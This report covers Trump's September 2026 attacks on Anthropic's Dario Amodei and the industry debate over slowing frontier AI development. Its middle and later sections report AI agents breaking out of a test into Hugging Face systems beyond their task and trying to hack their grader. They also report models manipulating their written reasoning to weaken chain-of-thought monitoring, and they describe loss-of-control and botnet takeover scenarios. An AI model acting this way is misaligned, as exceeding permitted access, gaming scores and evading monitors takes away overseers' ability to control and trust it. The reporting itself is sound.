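# Trump's attacks on Anthropic in September 2026 and the calls to slow AI development

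## Anthropic, Trump's AI policy and the warnings of early September 2026

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called on the leading AI developers to slow down together. Within days President Donald Trump had rejected the idea, called fears of AI a hoax and mocked Amodei by name. The clash drew attention partly because of its timing. Kahn (2026) wrote in *Push for AI regulation mounts* that warnings of human extinction by current and former staff of AI companies had dominated the news around the world for a week.

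### Anthropic and its view of AI risk

Anthropic makes Claude, a family of AI models that write text and computer code and can carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. It is one of a few companies that build frontier models, the most capable models of their time. Its founders left OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, to start it in 2021. According to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), Anthropic has long pitched itself as more responsible and safety-minded than the other leading developers.

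*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) explains why Anthropic builds AI even though it thinks the technology is dangerous. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years and greatly speed up economic growth. He argues that if careful developers refuse to build it, people will lose those benefits or authoritarian governments will get the technology instead, but that building it too fast is reckless. Anthropic has therefore tried to build carefully and succeed commercially in order to push its rivals to compete on safety, which Amodei calls a "race to the top".

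The September dispute centres on the risk of loss of control, in which AI systems act against human wishes and people cannot stop or correct them. Amodei also lists misuse of AI for cyberattacks and bioterrorism, and serious economic disruption. Alignment is the work of making a model's behaviour and goals match what people want. It is already hard with present models, and the worry is greater for superintelligence, a hypothetical AI far more capable than any human.

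Amodei acknowledges that such talk gets the company accused of hype, "doomerism" (from "doomer", a dismissive name for someone who warns of an AI catastrophe) and regulatory capture, which means steering regulation to protect the firms already in the market. The accusation of hype had some force in September because Anthropic was preparing to sell shares. It had filed confidentially in June for a stock market listing and was reportedly aiming for mid-October, at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*. Nolan also points out that the company would have to set out its risks, perhaps including existential ones, in the prospectus. The listing therefore gave Anthropic a reason to make its product look powerful and an equally good reason not to make it look lethal.

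### The administration's AI policy

On 23 January 2025, in his first week back in office, Trump signed an executive order that revoked the policies President Biden had built on an earlier order about safe and trustworthy AI. The new goal was to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" (Tech Policy Press, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). Six months later the administration published America's AI Action Plan, a blueprint for faster innovation and less federal scrutiny. In June 2026 Trump signed a further order that let companies decide whether the government should review their new models. Congress had not attempted a comprehensive AI law (Garekar, *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, 2026).

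The main argument for this policy is competition with China. "Whoever wins AI, wins," Trump told reporters in September, adding that the United States was ahead and he wanted to keep it there. Basu (2026), in *I am the Hoax Buster*, gives less strategic reasons for the policy's appeal. AI has brought historic construction of data centres, chip factories and power plants, which Trump can point to as visible growth, along with a booming stock market and technology executives who compete for his attention.

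Both sides of the dispute talk about guardrails, but they mean somewhat different things. The word generally refers to rules, tests or limits meant to keep AI systems from causing harm, including the limits a company builds into its own models. Trump uses it for regulation he opposes. Even so, his administration had sometimes intervened in the affairs of AI companies, and it had already fought Anthropic twice in 2026, once over military use of Claude and once over foreign access to Anthropic's newest models.

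The person most closely associated with the policy, apart from Trump, is David Sacks, a venture capitalist and co-host of the "All-In" podcast. Trump appointed him White House "AI and crypto czar" in December 2024. In January 2026 Sacks warned that the country could "lose the AI race" through too much "pessimism", as Bove (2026) reported in *America could ‘lose the AI race’ because of too much ‘pessimism’*. He gave up the post in March, having used up the 130 days a year that a special government employee may work, according to DL News' *President Trump’s crypto czar is stepping down*. He stayed on as co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. Almost all of the first 13 members Trump named to the council were current or former chief executives of technology companies, including Jensen Huang of the chip designer Nvidia and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta. Taylor (2026),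 in *White House Announces PCAST Members*, found only one university scientist on the list. In September, Basu still described Sacks as an influential adviser, although he was no longer czar.

### How a slowdown became an industry proposal

An AI slowdown means companies deliberately building more capable models more slowly, so that safety work has time to catch up. Amodei calls it "pacing" and says it does not mean halting training or technical progress. Campaigners asked for a pause as early as 2023, but Amodei thinks that made little sense then, because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones.

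By the summer of 2026 the idea had spread inside the companies. On 28 July more than 1,200 employees of frontier developers published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools that a slowdown would need, but did not yet ask anyone to slow down. The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao. Days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a test and broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. According to a count that Zvi Mowshowitz reprinted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, nearly 10% of Anthropic's staff had signed, against about 3% at OpenAI and 2% at Google DeepMind, which suggests that concern, or at least willingness to sign, varied between the companies.

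The signatories went to the government because a company that slows down alone loses ground to less cautious rivals and cannot check whether they have slowed too. According to experts interviewed for Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026), the companies therefore wanted neutral, government-backed arrangements that could verify a slowdown and hold everyone to the same rules at the same time. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that week that he had discussed the need to pace development with White House officials, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Trump's officials had therefore heard the idea some six weeks before Trump denounced it.

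### Coxon's resignation and the staff warnings

The September warnings began at OpenAI on Sunday 6 September, when Pachocki published *An Alien Mind* (2026), an essay on recursive self-improvement that called for "extreme caution". In recursive self-improvement, AI systems do more and more of the work of designing their successors, so each generation may arrive faster than the last. OpenAI released figures the same day showing that its research organisation was using 3.1 days of work by AI agents for every day of human work, as Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*. People still set the priorities and decided what to scale up or stop.

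Pachocki was specifically concerned about monitoring. OpenAI checks its models largely by reading their "chain of thought", the reasoning they write out as they work. He reported that this method was becoming less reliable because newer models are better at manipulating their written reasoning and can do more without writing any. He concluded that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer, and he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common. He also thought the best argument for quickly training much smarter models was the need for defences against other AI. Kahn calls this circular, and Pachocki, who asks for both slowdowns and defences, does not really resolve it.

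Two days later, on 8 September, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He said that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that senior figures who softened this for the press expressed fear in private. He thought OpenAI's staff had not grasped what was at stake, while Anthropic's staff had, but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no rival would behave as responsibly as they would.

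By his own account, reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), Coxon, who was 27, had spent three years on pretraining research, the stage in which a model learns from a vast body of data and acquires most of its general ability. His work was therefore on making models more capable, though some coverage described him as a safety researcher. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had been at Anthropic for only four months. He said he had not seen the company compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he feared that it would, because people under pressure to race cut corners. He had no obvious financial motive to promote Anthropic, since he left two months before his shares in the company would have vested, though he still held equity in OpenAI.

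Coxon's post was therefore testimony about what people inside the companies believe, rather than a disclosure of wrongdoing. People better placed than he was quickly supported his account of those beliefs. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct. Hubinger put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at above 10% and said Anthropic did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Samuel Marks, who leads an Anthropic team working on overseeing AI systems, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Anna Wang, also at Anthropic and previously at Google DeepMind, called the sentiment common among her peers. Alex Turner, who had left Google DeepMind in June, said much the same of researchers he knew. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI was more guarded. He did not know what probability to put on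 literal extinction, but he found the pace "frankly terrifying".

After that week, it is hard to dispute that many insiders hold these fears, but their posts gave outsiders little way to check whether the fears are sound. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) took the warnings seriously but called them "impossible to validate or appraise". Numerical estimates of the risk predate September. In a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers by the research group AI Impacts, which Nolan cites, the typical respondent gave a 5% chance that AI advances would cause human extinction or something similarly severe, and 10% when the question was specifically about losing control of advanced AI. Security specialists were less alarmed. Artem Dinaburg, chief research scientist at the security company Trail of Bits, declined to predict the future but told Hall, in *AI insiders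 fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*, that the incidents so far had generally been security incidents and that better security practice was the more attainable place to start.

Coxon also drew criticism from Forlini (2026), who objected in Fortune that he had frightened people without telling them what to do. He partly addressed this objection the following week. According to Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings* (2026), he specifically disagreed with Anthropic's leadership over whether the United States and China could ever negotiate an alternative to the race.

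### Why this warning spread

Coxon's post had more than 100 million views within days. Earlier departures came nowhere near that, as Lichtenberg (2026) shows in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*. Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in May 2024 with a very similar complaint, drew 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma, who resigned from Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026 and warned that "the world is in peril", drew about 1 million in two days. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and far better known than any of them, had left Google in May 2023 so that he could speak freely about the risks. (Views are not people, since one person can view a post several times, but the gap is too wide for that to matter.)

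Lichtenberg's main explanation is that the public had changed. He uses the idea of the Overton window, the range of positions that are politically safe to hold at a given time. When Hinton spoke, ChatGPT was a few months old and data centres were not a political issue. In three separate opinion trackers, opposition to data centres became the majority view in February and March 2026. By September, 64% of respondents in a Reuters/Ipsos survey did not think it was good to build them rapidly, and 77% worried about higher electricity prices. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, and Josh Shapiro, the Democratic governor of Pennsylvania, had welcomed the industry, but over the summer both moved to pause or restrict data centre construction. On Lichtenberg's account, Coxon addressed people who already distrusted AI companies.

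Lichtenberg offers a second mechanism, which the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade. People come to find a claim plausible because they keep hearing it, then repeat it to others who do the same, whatever the evidence. Cascades can spread true claims as easily as false ones, so the size of Coxon's audience is not evidence of whether he was right, and it may make agreement look wider than it is.

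The data-centre explanation accounts for hostility to the industry, but the people in those polls were worried about electricity bills and local building, not extinction. Kahn, summarising his colleague's article, emphasises coverage of the Hugging Face break-in and other "rogue AI" episodes, people's own experience of using AI agents, and the approaching stock market listings, which fit the subject of the alarm better. Yet "Pacing the Frontier" appeared after opinion on data centres had turned and days after news of the break-in, and Lichtenberg still groups it with the earlier warnings. The statement asked for governance tools and did not use the word "extinction". Coxon wrote that AI could kill everyone, and within hours a senior Anthropic researcher agreed with him under his own name. Coxon's bluntness and the researcher's agreement probably contributed as much to the alarm as the public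 mood did.

Politicians from both parties responded within about 48 hours. Ted Cruz, a Republican senator from Texas, called the risk "scary as hell". Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont, said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for an international treaty. Sacks and his podcast co-hosts instead suggested that the backlash was a coordinated "psyop" tied to the election season.

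On Friday 11 September, Altman told Fortune's editor-in-chief, Alyson Shontell, that OpenAI favoured coordinating an industry-wide slowdown with its rivals, including Anthropic. He hinted that talks were already under way. He also ruled out a stock market listing for OpenAI in 2026, partly because of concerns about the safety of the latest models. Amodei published his essay the next day.

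## What Trump said about Anthropic and a slowdown

Trump dismissed the fear that AI could lead to human extinction two days before Amodei published his essay. Reporters asked him as he left Dallas on 10 September whether he had any concerns about this, and he replied, "No, I don't have any." He did worry that the United States would be in "a very bad position" if it did not "win AI", according to Business Standard's *Trump brushes aside warnings that AI could lead to human extinction* (2026). He said the United States led China by about a year, which he considered a lot.

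Trump had also met Altman that week on the sidelines of the Republican midterm convention in Dallas, according to an unnamed person familiar with the meeting cited in ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026). Altman told his staff the same week that OpenAI might slow its most advanced work, so Trump could have heard the case for a slowdown from someone other than Amodei.

### Reporters in Ireland and on Air Force One, 13 September

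Trump spent that weekend in Ireland for the Irish Open, a golf tournament at his family's resort in Doonbeg. Amodei had published his essay on Saturday. By Sunday, Altman had endorsed it, and so had Elon Musk, whose company makes the Grok models.

Trump told reporters there that "a lot of negative" forces were raising the subject and "shouldn't be bringing it up". The New Indian Express' *Trump dismisses AI safety warnings as ‘negative’ forces* (2026) also quotes him as saying that "they're bringing up things that won't happen". He did not say who these forces were. He spoke to reporters again that day on the Air Force One flight home.

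Trump's other theme that weekend was China. IrishCentral's *Donald Trump dismisses rising AI threats as "things that won’t happen"* (2026) reports that he boasted of the American lead and wanted "to keep it that way" because, he said, whoever wins AI wins. He also acknowledged a need for some regulation but offered no specifics, according to PBS News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). None of his reported remarks on Sunday named Amodei or Anthropic.

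### The "guardrails" post, 14 September

Trump attacked Amodei on Monday morning in a post on Truth Social, his social media platform. Moments earlier, Vice President JD Vance had told reporters that the best way to regulate AI would be "a consensus between both Congress and the administration", as Mitchell (2026) reported in *Trump Slams Anthropic CEO Who Sounded Alarm About AI Threats*. Several phrases in the next day's headlines came from Trump's post. *Trump Pours Cold Water on AI Slowdown* (Chitwood, 2026) reproduces most of it.

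It opened with the claim that "the only control or 'guardrails' that AI needs" was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". Trump added, referring to himself, that the United States "has that, in spades!"

He then turned to Amodei. He wrote that his administration "has stopped AI 'people' from doing bad, or potentially bad, 'things'", gave as his example "Dario (Anthropic!), who is now pretending to be a 'perfect little angel'", and promised that it would "continue to do so". He seems to be saying that the government had already stopped Anthropic from doing something harmful, and that Amodei's call for caution is insincere. Trump did not explain what the bad things were. He may have meant the Pentagon's decision to label the company a supply-chain risk, or the government's temporary restriction of its newest models in June. Scribner (2026) reported in *Trump says a strong, smart president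 is the only "guardrail" AI needs* that the White House did not immediately respond to Axios's request for comment.

In his next sentence, Trump extended the threat from Anthropic to the whole industry: "We already have tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power over these companies!" He did not name a statute or accuse any company of a particular offence, so this was a general warning and he announced no action.

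Trump then wrote that there was "a SICK conspiracy going on against AI and Data Centers" and that only China was happy about it. The accusation combines two groups that have little to do with each other, researchers who fear losing control of AI and residents who object to a data centre near their homes. Taken literally, it would also cover Texas's Republican governor, Greg Abbott, because of his move against data centres. Trump repeated in capitals that whoever wins AI wins. He closed with "Conspiracy Theorists, Treasonists, Traitors, and Leakers, BEWARE!" but did not say who had leaked or betrayed anything.

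Axios counted this as the third time in three days that Trump had pushed back against calls for AI safety regulation. Scribner's article mentions only Sunday's remarks and Monday's post. The other may be his answer in Dallas, but that would make three in five days. Scribner may instead have counted the remarks at Doonbeg and on the plane separately, which would make three in two days. Monday's post was much harsher than anything before it and was the only one of these statements to name an AI executive.

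### "Concerning AI" and the "Hoax Buster"

In a longer post on Monday, which began "Concerning AI", Trump addressed the executives as a group. He asked when, "in the History of Business", anyone had seen the leaders of an industry call for regulation that would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". He seemed to be implying that the executives are either foolish or insincere.

Trump made his broadest denial in the same post, calling "AI taking over the World, destroying Humanity, and all other things bad" "a HOAX". He compared it to the Russia investigation, Ukraine and his two impeachments, according to *‘I am the Hoax Buster’* in The Next Web (Stan, 2026). Trump believes his opponents invented or inflated a charge in each of these cases to damage him, so the comparison presented a dispute about technology as another attack on himself.

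Trump also wrote that AI and data centres were "the Greatest Economic Development Engine in History", and he made two factual claims to support the economic case. He wrote that Xi Jinping, China's president, had "just announced" that his government would not obstruct AI, but he did not say where Xi had announced it. He also wrote that Google wanted to build "a massive Plant in Finland" because American permits were too hard to get, and that he wanted the company to "change their thinking". Google had said the week before that it would invest €13 billion in four Finnish data centre sites, but Stan notes that Trump cited no statement from Google to support his claim about permits.

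Trump gave himself the nickname in a rapid series of three posts the same day. He wrote "I am the Hoax Buster" and repeated that the claim of an AI takeover was a hoax. Raw Story's *Trump crowns himself 'hoax buster' in cryptic post spree downplaying AI apocalypse* (2026) covered the series that afternoon. Trump also suggested that day that the people asking for guardrails had warned about climate change, which he calls a hoax too. Basu reported that he also accused Democrats of stoking the panic.

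### The call to Jensen Huang

On the same Monday, Trump phoned Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, during Huang's onstage interview at the All-In Summit in Los Angeles, and Huang put him on speakerphone. The summit belongs to the "All-In" podcast, whose hosts include David Sacks, so Trump was speaking to a friendly audience. He began by joking that Huang can design the most complex chip in the world but "can't figure out how to put you on speaker", as Stanciuc (2026) recounts in *Trump phoned Jensen Huang onstage at the All-In Summit*.

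Trump then repeated the message of the posts. He told Huang that "the robots will not be taking over", that AI would not either, and that "the whole thing is a hoax". He said opposition to AI was "just playing right into the hands" of people who did not want it to succeed. These might be "political people", he said, but it "could also be China". Huang replied, "We're not going to let that happen, sir," and the crowd applauded.

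Trump also complained about states that refuse permits for data centres, which he said make people and states wealthy. He called AI infrastructure "the oil of the next 20, 25 years" and "bigger than the internet", according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang puts Trump on speakerphone while downplaying AI risks* (2026). Nvidia's shares fell 3.4% that day, amid a wider drop in technology stocks, because a slowdown in AI development could slow spending on chips.

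Some evidence suggests that Trump softened the message before he hung up. *Amazing moment as President Trump calls Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* (E. Pluribus Unum, 2026), a post on the conservative forum Free Republic, reproduces an AI-generated summary of the four-minute video. In the summary, Trump accepts that the country should proceed "prudently" but rejects any shutdown or heavy restriction. He also credits his understanding of AI to common sense and to the genes he shares with a late uncle who taught at MIT. An AI-generated summary is poor evidence by itself, but Life.ru's *Трамп созвонился с главой Nvidia и устроил импровизированный стендап* (2026), a Russian report whose headline calls the performance improvised stand-up, also reports that Trump conceded that AI needs careful development.

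Huang agreed with the president on the phone, but in the rest of the interview he was more careful and stopped well short of calling the whole thing a hoax. He called predictions that AI could end the world "not grounded in science" and thought the panic had created a false choice between innovation and safety. He also praised Coxon for "great courage" and said that organisations should take whistleblowers seriously. Scribner (2026) reported in *Trump and Jensen Huang unite against AI doomers in surprise on-stage call* that Huang said AI developers who feel their company is "out of control" should slow down or pause. Amodei could accept most of this, although he wants the leading companies to slow down together, while Huang was leaving the decision to each of them. Huang also has a clear financial interest in avoiding a slowdown, since it might leave Nvidia with unsold chips.

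### What he aimed at Anthropic

Very little of this was about Anthropic in particular. In the reported statements, Trump attacked Amodei by name in only one sentence of one post. That sentence included the "perfect little angel" insult and the claim that the government had already stopped him. The threat of criminal and regulatory power and the question about bankruptcy were directed at AI companies and their leaders in general. His claims about "negative forces", a conspiracy and a hoax were aimed at everyone who had raised the alarm, along with Democrats, opponents of data centres and possibly China.

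Trump mocked Amodei but not Altman or Musk, although Altman had said that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness" and Musk had agreed with the call to slow down. The reason may simply be that Amodei had started the weekend's debate. But Trump's sentence about him refers to what the government had already done to his company, and it reads like the continuation of an older quarrel. Trump did not address anything in the essay, including its proposals for how companies might slow down together.

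### Trump's argument

Trump never set out his case in order. Assembled from his statements between 10 and 14 September, and put as strongly as they allow, it runs roughly as follows:

1. AI will be a main source of national wealth and power for decades, and the country that leads in it will get most of the benefit.
2. The United States leads China by about a year, but it could lose that lead.
3. China will not slow down, whatever American companies do.
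4. A slowdown in the United States, whether companies agree on it or the law requires it, would therefore give away some or all of the lead.
5. AI will not take over the world or destroy humanity, so a slowdown would not prevent any such catastrophe.
6. AI companies can still do harm, but a capable president can stop them with the criminal and regulatory powers the government already has, as this one stopped Anthropic.
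7. Therefore the United States should not slow AI development, and it does not need new rules to keep AI safe.

The fifth premise is stronger than the argument needs. Someone who thought a takeover was possible but very unlikely could reach the same conclusion if they also thought falling behind China was the greater danger. In September, Trump instead said that these things "won't happen".

The conspiracy is missing from the list because it concerns the motives of the people giving the warnings, and a person with bad motives can still be right. Motives still matter because outsiders mostly have to take the word of AI researchers and executives, which would be less trustworthy if they were acting for political reasons or for China. The question about "oblivion and bankruptcy" also appears meant to make the executives' motives look suspicious.

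### Where the statements conflict

Trump's statements conflict most clearly on regulation. On Sunday he accepted that AI needs some. On Monday morning he wrote that the only control it needs is a president, minutes after his vice president had talked about working with Congress. On the phone to Huang, if the accounts of his remark are right, he again favoured prudence. These statements are consistent if he accepts the powers the government already has and objects only to new ones. His Monday post partly supports this reading, since he boasts in it of "REGULATORY power". But he would then have conceded very little on Sunday, when reporters had asked him about rules that AI might need in future.

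He also called the danger a hoax while taking credit for averting it. If AI companies can do "bad, or potentially bad" things that the president must stop, at least some concerns about AI are real. Trump could answer that he was distinguishing misconduct by companies, which he polices, from a takeover by machines, which he thinks is fantasy. That distinction is reasonable, and the sixth premise above depends on it, but it conflicts with his "Concerning AI" post, which includes "all other things bad" in the hoax.

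His view of the executives is also unclear. He suggested that Amodei was only pretending to be good, which implies a selfish motive. He also said that the regulation these executives want would ruin them, which is hard to reconcile with that motive. Perhaps he thinks they expect weak rules, since he wrote of regulation "strongly implemented", but he did not say so.

Trump described the US lead over China as large when he wanted credit for it, but as fragile when someone proposed slowing down. Both descriptions can be true if AI advances so fast that a year's lead can vanish quickly, but that pace is close to what Amodei was worried about.

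### How outlets framed the episode

Many outlets presented the episode as an outburst. The Associated Press, in a report carried by ABC News, wrote that Trump "lashed out" against concerns about rogue AI, and compared his claim to be a sufficient guardrail with his 2016 line "I alone can fix it". Scribner also used "lashed out". Trump "resists calls for a slowdown and lashes out at Anthropic", according to the subheading of Kahn's Fortune newsletter on 15 September. This is accurate about the morning post, but someone who read only the subheading might think Anthropic was Trump's main subject.

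The headline of Mitchell's article for the conservative Daily Signal also began with the attack on Amodei. Chitwood's headline for TheWrap, an entertainment news site, put the guardrail claim first and the attack second. The Irish Times' *Donald Trump says attempts to limit artificial intelligence* (2026) led with the "sick conspiracy". Compton's *Trump calls Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang during summit* (2026), for Fox Business, led with the phone call.

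Outlets differed more over whether the fears were justified, though not strictly along party lines. The left-leaning site Truthout called the concerns legitimate in its headline, *Describing Himself as a “Hoax Buster,” Trump Dismisses Legitimate AI Concerns* (Walker, 2026). But Mitchell, writing for conservative readers, described Amodei as sounding the alarm on "the dangers posed by rapidly developing AI" and did not suggest they were imaginary. Euronews' *Enter the hoax buster* (2026) contrasted Trump's dismissal with the worries of Europe and China, which makes him look isolated abroad.

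Basu offered more interpretation than the others. He thought Trump was rewriting a complex debate in the "partisan grammar" of his movement, with its talk of hoaxes and traitors, and that Trump had come to see the AI boom as his own and the safety warnings as an attempt to deny him his place in history. This reading explains why Trump wrote so much about himself in a post about how to control AI, though no reporter can verify what he feels about his legacy.

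## Amodei's proposal and how Anthropic answered the attacks

Amodei had long relied on a "race to the top" to make AI safer. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* he concluded that this was no longer enough and that the leading companies would also have to improve their models more slowly. Two developments in the summer of 2026 had changed his mind.

One was the speed of AI progress. He wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly that summer, mainly because of recursive self-improvement. He thinks this process could move faster than people's ability to understand and control the results, and that companies should pursue it "very carefully, if at all".

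The other was the break-in at Hugging Face in July. OpenAI's agents attacked systems unrelated to their task, which nobody had asked them to do. They sacrificed themselves for the success of the group and tried to hack the "grader" scoring their performance. Amodei accepts that the incident hurt no one and did little economic damage. But he fears that in 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm that is just as badly aligned could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers under one controller, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Milder incidents had happened elsewhere in the industry, including at Anthropic, so he wants every frontier company to act as if the break-in had been its own.

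The botnet forecast is Amodei's judgement. It assumes capabilities will keep growing quickly while alignment stays about as poor as it was in July. The forecast could be wrong if progress slows or alignment work improves, and he is asking for both.

### The three steps

A company can take the first step of Amodei's plan by itself. Each frontier company would give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access to its work, much like its employees have. Vonk (2026) writes in *Anthropic wants to slow AI down* that the inspectors would get a desk, an access badge and a laptop inside the building. Amodei gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, as an example of a suitable evaluator, and Kahn describes it as Amodei's preferred partner.

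The evaluators would check whether the company follows its own safety practices and commitments, and would report incidents. They would also help assess alignment in finished models and in the training processes that produce them. Without access to training, a company could publicly promise to slow down while secretly speeding up. Amodei calls such access the key step to verifying any promise about pace. Anthropic committed to it immediately, and he asked governments to require the same of its competitors. He cites banking as a precedent, since regulators sometimes place supervisors among a bank's employees.

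In the second step, frontier companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress". The word "unchecked" suggests that a company could still move fairly quickly once outsiders had confirmed that its safeguards were adequate.

Some of this coordination might currently be illegal. US antitrust law forbids competitors from agreeing to restrain trade, and an agreement between rivals to hold back better products could look like a cartel. Amodei says some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and will need government support. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*, reported this as a request for an antitrust waiver, which would let the companies coordinate on safety without fear of prosecution.

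According to an article in Lawfare, real and perceived uncertainty about antitrust law discourages frontier developers from working together on safety, and the problem is most acute for a coordinated pause. The article quotes a market-leading developer as expecting to "slow down or temporarily pause" if others at or near the frontier verifiably did so too. Each company can publish such a conditional promise separately, but legal trouble is more likely if they negotiate the conditions with each other.

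Two days after Amodei published his request, Trump boasted of his "CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over AI companies. He did not mention antitrust law, but his Justice Department enforces it, so his posts probably made the companies' lawyers more nervous.

In the third step, Amodei wants the United States and other democratic governments to try to coordinate with authoritarian ones "to the extent this is possible", while taking seriously how hard it is to verify that the other side complies. China is the most important of those governments, and its first response was discouraging. On 14 September Guo Jiakun, a Foreign Ministry spokesman, complained that "fear-mongering, confrontation, competition" would disrupt the global governance of AI, Scribner reported.

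Amodei does not insist on taking the steps in order, and he expects some to be much harder than others. In September, only the first step was a commitment. The other two were requests to competitors and governments, including the US government, which rejected the idea within two days.

### Why an extra year or two might help

The case for a slowdown depends on capabilities and alignment progressing at different speeds. Roughly speaking, a model's capabilities determine how much damage it could do, and its alignment determines how likely it is to do it. If capabilities improve faster, models will become powerful enough for a failure to be catastrophic while failures are still common. Slowing the growth in capabilities postpones that point and gives researchers more time to work on alignment.

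Amodei believes that "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong, if companies spend the time on alignment. The slowdown would have to last longer than the time it gained. For example, if models would reach the critical level in two years at the current pace, halving the pace would gain two years, but companies would have to hold back for four.

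His confidence comes from the models researchers can now study, which he calls "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and what happens when companies build it badly. He writes that trying to solve alignment with the models of 2023 would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria, because those models could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone in a significant way. He also wants the public to have time to decide how society should use the technology.

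The analogy can also be used to argue against his plan. If superintelligent systems differ from today's models as much as people differ from bacteria, research on today's models may not apply to them, and the extra time would be less useful than he expects. A defender of the plan could reply that current models already deceive, cheat and attack computers, so researchers can at least study the right kinds of failure. That seems a reasonable answer for the next few generations of models. It is weaker for systems much more capable than any human, which people who fear extinction worry about most.

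### How far Amodei had moved since June

Amodei had made a narrower proposal three months earlier in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He compared frontier models to cars, aeroplanes and drugs, which are essential to a modern economy but can kill many people if companies design them badly. His model for regulating AI was the Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates aircraft safety in the United States.

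Under the June proposal, an outside body would have to test every model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. The tests would cover four risks:

- cyberattacks
- biological weapons
- loss of control
- automated research that could make the other three worse

The government could block or deter the deployment of a model that posed unacceptable risks. The tester could be a government agency or a private organisation that the government authorised and inspected. Developers would also have to protect their models' weights (the files that contain what a model has learned) with strong security and report safety incidents promptly.

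That proposal already went beyond Anthropic's earlier position. In 2025 the company supported laws that only required developers to disclose safety procedures and test results and report serious incidents, because Amodei thought nobody yet knew enough about the risks to write good rules. By June he thought the risks were "clearly here".

Under the June proposal, a regulator would decide whether the public could use a finished system. By then the company would already have trained it and might be using it internally, perhaps to build its successor. The September plan applies earlier, during training, and tries to limit how fast the whole industry moves. It is weaker in one respect, because the June proposal would have been binding law, whereas Anthropic's September commitment was voluntary and the rest of the plan depended on others agreeing.

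Amodei wrote in June that more aggressive measures might become necessary, "perhaps relatively soon", if AI came to resemble nuclear material more than aircraft, but he did not want to get ahead of the evidence. He also said he was grateful that Trump's executive order had moved incrementally towards a larger role for government.

### What Altman, Musk and Hassabis promised

Altman replied on X the day the essay appeared. In the post, reproduced in *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026), he agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and said that this had been a main topic of discussion at OpenAI in recent weeks. He called independent evaluators with employee-like access "a great idea" and added, "we will do the same." He did not name an evaluator or a starting date but promised to share more soon.

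Altman had been more specific about the slowdown the day before, in the Fortune interview. He named SpaceX (which owns Musk's AI business), Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic as companies OpenAI might coordinate with, and hinted that they might announce something soon. Kahn reported that Altman also said he would have no problem telling investors that OpenAI had put safety first at a financial cost, since it had warned them of this possibility when they invested. Altman therefore matched Amodei's first step and supported the second.

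Musk responded, "Dario is right." Stanciuc, who reports that Altman would match the evaluator pledge, says only that Musk agreed. *Dario Is Right* (Grech, 2026) treats Musk's response as support that required nothing of him. But Musk had held a similar position for longer than Amodei, and had signed the 2023 open letter that called for a pause in AI development.

Parekh (2026), in *'All Together Now' in AI*, writes that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, like Altman and Musk, had publicly backed the idea by Saturday night. Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Trump allies open new front against Anthropic CEO over AI "doomerism"*, also include him among the executives who called for slower development. His support for the aim is a much weaker commitment than Altman's promise to let outsiders in.

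Together these companies build most of the models the United States uses to compete with China, so even vague agreement was a change. But the agreement soon proved limited. By Grech's account, neither Altman nor Musk had defended the position by 17 September, three days after Trump's posts. Parekh had also counted Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, among the supporters. Ten days later, Curi and Caputo described Nadella as working, like Nvidia's Jensen Huang, on a more positive message about AI's benefits. Nadella could believe in both the benefits and the slowdown, as Amodei does, but none of Amodei's peers seemed eager to argue with the president about it.

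### Who would gain from a slowdown

Many critics thought Amodei was asking for rules that would suit his own company. In *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, Trent (2026) wrote that "frontier" is a word that "sounds like statesmanship and functions like a moat". On this view, warnings of catastrophe advertise the power of Anthropic's products, and slower competition protects its position.

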